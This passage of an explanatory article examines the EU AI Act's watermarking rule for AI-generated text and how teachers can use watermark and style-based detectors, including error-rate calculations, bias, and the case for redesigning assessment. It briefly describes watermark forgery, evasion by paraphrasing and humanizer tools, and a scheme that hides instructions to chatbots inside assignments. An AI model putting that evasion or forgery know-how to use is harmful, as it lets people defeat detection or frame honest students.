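4. **A common test.** Researchers and companies should measure watermarks in the same way, with separate results for different languages and types of content.
5. **Connected detectors.** People should be able to submit a text in a standard way and get a scored answer from each provider.

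A company could meet the first two requirements on its own, and fairly cheaply. Producing matched answers requires little more than changing a setting, and Google has already compared Gemini's ratings with and without its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues also argue that publishing the settings would not help people remove the watermark, since paraphrasing works without them. The other three requirements need institutions that do not yet exist. The European Commission could help, because Article 50(7) allows it to adopt binding common rules on marking and detection if the Code proves inadequate.

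The demand for scores conflicts with Meta's findings that detailed scores help attackers. Nemecek and colleagues allow for a compromise in which only accredited researchers see the scores and everyone else gets a simple verdict. Some checks do not need scores. To test a claimed false positive rate of 1%, a university could submit essays that students wrote before chatbots existed. If the detector flagged none of 300 such essays, the true rate for that kind of writing would very probably be below 1%, because a detector with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

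Access has improved a little since the argument about verification was made in September. Independent researchers can now apply to use Anthropic's detector, though Anthropic decides whom to accept. Those with access might be able to measure, for example, how often it flags human-written essays that Claude has only proofread. The EU's AI Office could check much of what researchers cannot, but its findings would help the public only if it published enough detail about error rates and keys.

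Students have the most immediate reason to want an independent check. If a detector wrongly attributes a student's essay to Claude, the student needs help from the company that produced the result to challenge it. Nemecek and colleagues want a separate procedure for such disputes, but the Code does not provide one.

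## What the rule can do for teachers

Suppose a history teacher in Dublin receives a 300-word essay that reads nothing like the student's earlier work, and suspects that a chatbot wrote it. Article 50(2) requires the chatbot's provider to mark such text. For the mark to help this teacher, four things must be true:

1. The chatbot adds a watermark to its text.
2. The student reached the chatbot in a way that the watermark covers.
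3. Enough of the watermarked wording is still in the essay.
4. The teacher can get the essay to the right provider's detector.

Even if each of these held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all four would hold in only 41% of cases.

Claude and Gemini watermark their text, and ChatGPT should now do so in the EU, but a student may have used another tool. Hundreds of freely available models add no mark, as Strejc points out in *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

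The same model may also watermark one student's essay and not another's. Essays that ChatGPT wrote in September 2026 have no watermark, and a student in Belfast who uses ChatGPT today still gets unmarked text because OpenAI has not extended the watermark to the UK.

Universities that run their own chatbots may have to make sure the output is watermarked. The University of Amsterdam's UvA AI Chat uses outside models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hemmer reports in *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* that the university is checking whether the providers' watermarks survive processing by its software. It is also checking whether it counts as a provider under the AI Act, which would require it to make sure the output is marked. For OpenAI's models, that could mean switching on a watermark that is off by default. Without marking, the chatbot that the university recommends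 could be the easiest source of essays with no watermark.

A text's length, editing and language affect how much of the watermark survives. The Dublin teacher has an advantage because companies have mostly published test results for English. Strejc reports detection rates of only 42% to 69% for ChatGPT's watermark in unedited passages in European languages, but does not say how long the passages were.

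Translation is harder still. Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that watermarks designed to survive translation fail in languages with less training data. They propose a detector that translates a text back into other languages, chosen from 133 candidate languages, and looks for the version with the strongest watermark. This could help catch a student who generates an essay in English and hands in an Estonian translation. But testing many versions of a text, like running many detectors, requires a stricter threshold.

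Getting access to a detector may be the hardest part for a single teacher. Anthropic accepts applications from educational organisations, so the school would probably have to apply. OpenAI decides on access case by case, and Rijo quotes "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as the company's reason for keeping its detector off the public web. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

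### Checking 200 essays

Suppose now that the school has access to OpenAI's detector and checks 200 essays of about 300 words each. The calculation below makes four assumptions:

- The detector wrongly flags 1% of essays without a watermark.
- Every AI-written essay comes from ChatGPT with the watermark on.
- The other students did not use ChatGPT for their wording.
- The detection rates from OpenAI's tests of its ChatGPT watermark also hold for these essays: 95% for unedited text, and 17% after someone has replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms.

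If 40 of the 200 essays are unedited ChatGPT text, the detector flags 38 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 160, or 1.6 essays on average, so roughly one flag in 25 is wrong.

If only 10 essays come from ChatGPT and the students have replaced a quarter of the words, the detector flags 1.7 of them on average. It also flags 1.9 of the other 190 essays. Slightly more than half of the flags are wrong, and the detector misses about eight of the ten AI-written essays.

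If nobody had used ChatGPT, the detector would still flag about two of the 200 essays on average, and it would flag four or more about one time in seven. Four flags are therefore little evidence that anyone cheated. Forty flags would be strong evidence that many students had used ChatGPT, though not that any particular student had.

The table compares these results with other ways of checking.

| 200 essays, of which | Length | False positive rate | ChatGPT essays flagged | Other essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
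|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from ChatGPT, unedited | 300 words | 1% | 38 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 from ChatGPT, edited | 300 words | 1% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 10 from ChatGPT, edited; three detectors | 300 words | 1% each | 1.9 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 10 from ChatGPT, edited | 1,500 words | 1% | 5 to 8 | 1.9 | 20% to 28% |
| 10 from ChatGPT, edited | 1,500 words | 0.1% | 2 to 5 | 0.2 | 4% to 8% |

A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used might run three providers' detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked essays and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unwatermarked essay is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, nearly triple the rate for one detector. In the table, the extra detectors catch almost no additional AI-written essays because all of those essays come from ChatGPT. In a real class, they would also catch some essays from Claude and Gemini.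 To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a threshold that gives a rate of about 0.33%.

Detection works better on longer essays, so a stricter threshold becomes practical at 1,500 words, even for edited text. The figures for that length are estimates based on how detection improved with length in OpenAI's tests. For short, unedited essays, the same method suggests that at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would still catch about 32 of the 40 and wrongly flag an honest student about once in every six such batches.

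Teachers cannot choose the threshold if the detector gives only a yes or no result. They also have to trust that the 1% target holds for their students' essays, because Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrates its detector.

For essays in other languages, Strejc's figures imply that the detector would catch between 17 and 28 of 40 unedited ChatGPT essays. At a 1% false positive rate, more than nine in ten flags would still be correct, so a lower detection rate would mainly mean that more AI-written essays go undetected.

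### Checking one suspicious essay

The Dublin teacher is not screening 200 essays but already suspects one. A flag is worth more in this situation. Its effect can be calculated with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate).

The second factor is 95% ÷ 1% = 95 for unedited text and 17 for text with a quarter of the words replaced. If the teacher thinks there is an even chance that ChatGPT wrote the essay, the odds are 1 to 1 before the check and 95 to 1 or 17 to 1 after a flag.

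| Chance before the check that ChatGPT wrote the essay | Words replaced | Chance after a flag | Chance after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 99% | 5% |
| 50% | A quarter | 94% | 46% |
| 5% | None | 83% | 0.3% |
| 5% | A quarter | 47% | 4% |

A starting chance of 50% should rest on specific evidence, such as a reference to a book that does not exist or a student who cannot explain the main argument. A vague feeling that the essay is too polished may justify only a much lower figure. If a school uses the balance of probabilities, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not, a flag on an edited essay with a starting chance of 5% does not meet even that standard.

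A missing watermark clears a student only if the teacher can rule out editing and other chatbots. In the table, when an edited essay is not flagged, the chance that it is AI-written falls only from 50% to 46%. A negative result is weaker still if students may have used other chatbots. Suppose 40 of the 200 essays are unedited AI text but only 20 of those come from ChatGPT. An essay that OpenAI's detector does not flag would still have a 12% chance of being AI-written, down from 20% before the check.

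### A correct flag is not proof of cheating

The calculations so far treat a flag as correct if ChatGPT produced the wording, but a misconduct case has to establish whether the student broke the rules of the course. Many courses allow some uses of AI, and a watermark shows that AI was involved without establishing who authored the work.

Suppose the school allows students to translate their own drafts with ChatGPT. Of the 200 students, 20 do so and another 20 have ChatGPT write the whole essay. If the detector recognises both kinds of text equally well, it flags 19 translations, 19 AI-written essays and 1.6 essays without a watermark. Technical errors make up 4% of the flags, but with the permitted translations included, 52% of the flags point to students who did nothing wrong.

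Permitted use of AI may be common. *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British undergraduates said they used AI in their assessments. Such use can include asking a chatbot to explain a concept, which leaves no AI wording in the essay. But with AI use this widespread, a school that wants to act on watermarks first has to say exactly which uses it forbids.

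Forgery is a rarer problem, but a student could raise it in a hearing. United Nations University describes 2024 research from ETH Zurich in which attackers sent many queries to a watermarked model to learn its pattern, then put a false watermark on human-written text. More than 80% of the forgeries succeeded, at a cost of under $50. Later experiments by Meta's researchers suggest that some newer designs resist such attacks much better. A malicious classmate is therefore unlikely to have caused a flag, but a school could not rule this out without the provider's help.

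Several writers conclude that a watermark should start an inquiry but not decide its outcome. *A watermark is not proof*, akesha's blog post about academic integrity, proposes that a detected Claude watermark may support a conversation with a student but should not by itself lead to an allegation, a lower grade or a disciplinary finding, and that school policies should say so plainly. Anthropic gives a similar warning, but United Nations University doubts that it reaches the people who need it, since a professor is unlikely to read Anthropic's help pages before acting on a result.

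Whether a flag leads to a conversation or an allegation matters because false flags accumulate. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree has a 26% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If every flag led to a hearing, about a quarter of such students would face one.

In the conversation, the teacher could ask for notes, earlier drafts or the document's version history, and then ask the student to explain a few choices in the essay. Checking a second essay by the same student can also help, because a new essay without a watermark has only a 1% chance of being flagged, even if the first was flagged by chance. If both essays were flagged, chance would be a very weak explanation, though permitted translation would still be a good one.

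If the case goes further, the school should keep the exact text it checked, the signed copy of the result it can request under the Code, and the stated false positive rate, and give the student all three.

### Style-based detectors such as Pangram and Turnitin

Until watermark detectors are widely available, many teachers will keep using detectors that analyze writing style. OpenAI withdrew its own style-based detector after only about six months, according to the University of Luxembourg, but the best ones have improved a great deal since then.

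*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. The test used many human and AI-generated texts of different lengths, on different topics and from different models. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram did best, and almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It also largely kept its accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text that had gone through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to make it look human.

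Jabarian and Imas compared the detectors by setting the highest false positive rate an institution would accept, then measuring how much AI text each detector still caught. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without becoming much worse at detecting AI text. In the example with 160 honest essays, a rate of 0.5% would mean 0.8 false flags on average.

On these figures, Pangram looks better for teachers than a watermark detector. It works on passages much shorter than 200 tokens and on text that has been rewritten, and it does not depend on the provider's cooperation. This weakens the common argument that watermarks are valuable because style-based detectors hardly work.

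Watermarks still have an advantage over style-based detectors because their false positive rate can largely be calculated, while a style-based detector's rate is measured on a particular set of texts. That rate may be higher for writing by 15-year-olds or for chemistry reports, and the detector may catch less AI-generated text when a new model with a different style comes out. Jabarian and Imas finished their study in August 2025, and the leading models have changed since then.

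They also did not test Turnitin, so their results are little evidence of how well it works. In a July 2026 report, which Bassett cites, Turnitin said its software had detected some AI use in more than 53% of the Australian university submissions it processed, but that figure does not measure how often the software was right.

Bassett reports that a growing number of institutions have stopped using detectors despite the better test results. Their reasons include concerns about accuracy, bias and fair procedure. Students outside Australia have also won legal challenges, including one at Adelphi University in New York. Greater accuracy would address only some of these concerns. A student who receives a score of "98% AI" may have no way to find out which sentences caused it or to show that it is wrong. A watermark detector that gives only a yes or no would create the same problem.

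A school might combine the two kinds of detector, because they look for different things. If both flag an essay, a chance error is much less likely than if only one does. But two flags would not show that a student broke the rules, since an essay the student had permission to translate with AI could contain both a watermark and a typical AI style.

### Students who write in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness in AI detection is from 2023. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven style-based detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated but made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

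The likely cause was that these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use common phrases, so their text is more predictable. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. The detectors thus tended to reject essays the students had written alone and accept the versions edited by an AI.

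Later studies show that this bias is avoidable. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Pangram's near-zero error rate in Jabarian and Imas' study is also encouraging, although the rate for a small group could be higher than the average. The 61% error rate therefore describes detectors from early 2023 and shouldn't be quoted for current ones.

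It also doesn't apply directly to watermarks. A watermark's scores come from a secret key, so a common word is no more likely to get a high score than a rare one. An honest student with a small vocabulary should have the same 1% risk of a false flag as anyone else, as long as the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

If a style-based detector mistakes a student's natural way of writing for AI, it may do so in every essay, and the repeated flags will look like confirmation. Watermark detection has no direct bias against a writing style, so a chance match with a watermark key is unlikely to recur in the student's next essay.

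Watermarks can still affect students unequally, as OpenAI warned in 2024, because some groups have more reason to use AI for permitted help with language. Suppose a course has 100 native and 100 non-native speakers and allows AI translation and rewording. If 5 of the native speakers and 30 of the non-native speakers use it, and nobody cheats, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate produces these results:

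| Group | Students who used permitted AI help | Flags on their essays | Flags on other essays | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 native speakers | 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 | About 6 |
| 100 non-native speakers | 30 | 28.5 | 0.7 | About 29 |

The false positive rate is 1% in both groups, but non-native speakers receive five times as many flags. A school could prevent much of the harm by asking students to declare permitted use when they hand in an essay, so that a teacher can check a flag against the declaration. The size of the difference between the groups in practice is unknown because no provider has published separate results for different groups of users, as Nemecek and colleagues point out.

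### Why some educators welcome watermarks

Academic cheating was one of the original reasons for developing text watermarks. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson began with cheating when asked to describe the problem he was trying to solve.

Academica's *How watermarking offers a solution to AI-based cheating* summarises the argument by Shreeharsh Kelkar of the University of California, Berkeley, that a watermark could help to identify AI text without making the models worse. Jisc (2025), which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, also sees clear benefits for academic integrity. It adds that students and teachers could check whether AI wrote an article they want to cite.

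Teachers who welcome the rule may also value AI. Eaton, Moya Figueroa and colleagues (2026) found that educators in their study considered AI skills essential for future work. But the educators also thought students must do the generative part of writing themselves, because the "productive struggle" of finding ideas and words helps them learn to think. In this view, a student who skips that part loses something even if the essay is good, so a tool that makes skipping it riskier protects the student's education as well as the grade.

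A watermark can deter cheating without catching everyone. Many students who turn to a chatbot the night before a deadline want to save time, and careful rewriting to avoid detection uses up some of the time saved. The risk of being caught also grows with each essay. Even at a detection rate of 17%, a student who hands in ten edited ChatGPT essays has an 84% chance of being flagged at least once.

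A school could use this pattern to be fairer and more effective. If it acted only after two of a student's ten essays were flagged, the student with ten edited ChatGPT essays would have a 53% chance of reaching that point. For a student whose ten essays contain no watermark, the chance would be 0.4%, compared with almost 10% if the school acted on a single flag. However, the school would have to check every essay and keep records on all its students, including the honest ones. Students who regularly use AI translation with permission would also reach two flags quickly.

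The law also removes part of an older objection to watermarks. In 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, according to internal OpenAI documents quoted by Willison (2024). Willison concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage while determined cheats moved to another chatbot. Now that the rule applies to all providers in the EU, a company that complies loses less to its competitors, although determined cheats can still find an unmarked model.

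According to the same documents, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users expected tools for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations.

Kelkar also describes a kind of watermark that does not depend on AI companies. A program in the school's learning platform changes the text of an assignment so that any chatbot's answer will contain a recognisable pattern. For example, it might add an instruction to use certain unusual words. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot would pass on the instruction without noticing.

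Hiding an instruction in an assignment that tells a chatbot to put a pattern in its answer could work even with a model that has no watermark of its own, and the school could check the result itself. But a student can defeat it by retyping the question, and a chatbot may ignore the instruction or point it out. The hidden text could also confuse blind students, whose screen readers may read it aloud. As with other watermarks, a student who asks a chatbot only to explain the assignment might pick up the pattern from its answer.

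### Why others prefer to redesign assessment

Bassett, who is responsible for academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks teachers and institutions would be unwise to rely on watermarks or detectors. Students can evade both, and the tools can give "a sense of false security". Bassett recommends that educators spend less effort policing AI and instead change their assessments so that students have to demonstrate what they have learned.

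The argument for redesigning assignments holds however good the detectors are. A teacher who watches a student solve a problem or discuss a draft has direct evidence of what the student can do. Even a perfect watermark detector would show only where the words came from, and a student could write every word of an essay without AI but copy the ideas from a friend.

Some authorities have chosen a stricter form of redesign. In August 2026, according to Bassett, the Australian state of New South Wales moved to ban take-home assignments for students in Year 12, the final year of school. Students find it much harder to use a chatbot unnoticed when their work is supervised, whether or not the chatbot adds a watermark.

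The ban on take-home work also rules out essays that students research and revise over several weeks. An exam cannot easily replace that slow work, where much of the "productive struggle" happens. Eaton and colleagues describe a "post-plagiarism era", in which AI is part of ordinary learning and communication and schools have to reconsider what they mean by authorship and originality. They stress that educators still care about honesty. For them, better assessment would include teaching students to use AI openly, which the ban doesn't do.

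As a compromise, the University of Luxembourg suggests that students may use a text generator for inspiration or guidance, but the final work must reflect their own research and words. A watermark suits this policy fairly well because it reveals copied wording more readily than borrowed ideas. It would suit a ban on all AI use much less well, since a student could get the whole argument from ChatGPT and write it up in their own words, which would carry no watermark.

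A school can keep assigning long essays if teachers talk to students about their work, but this takes time. Ten minutes with each of 200 students adds up to more than 33 hours. Talking only to the 40 or so students whom a detector had flagged would take less than seven. But the school would then miss everyone who had used a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text, and students would soon treat an invitation to talk as an accusation. Adding 20 students chosen at random would reduce both problems and bring the total to about ten hours.

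Watermarks could also show a university where redesign is most urgent. Strejc thinks they are useful for measuring how much AI text there is in a large collection, even though they will not help teachers to judge a single document. The calculation corrects the share of flagged essays for both kinds of error:

share of watermarked essays = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate).

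If a detector flags 80 of 1,000 essays, with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, the estimated share of essays written with AI is (8% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 9%. If editing has reduced the detection rate to 40%, the same 80 flags give an estimate of about 18%. The true share is uncertain, and the estimate leaves out essays written with chatbots that the detector does not cover. But if one assignment produces ten times as many flags as another of similar length and subject, the department has good reason to review that assignment first, and can do so without accusing any student.
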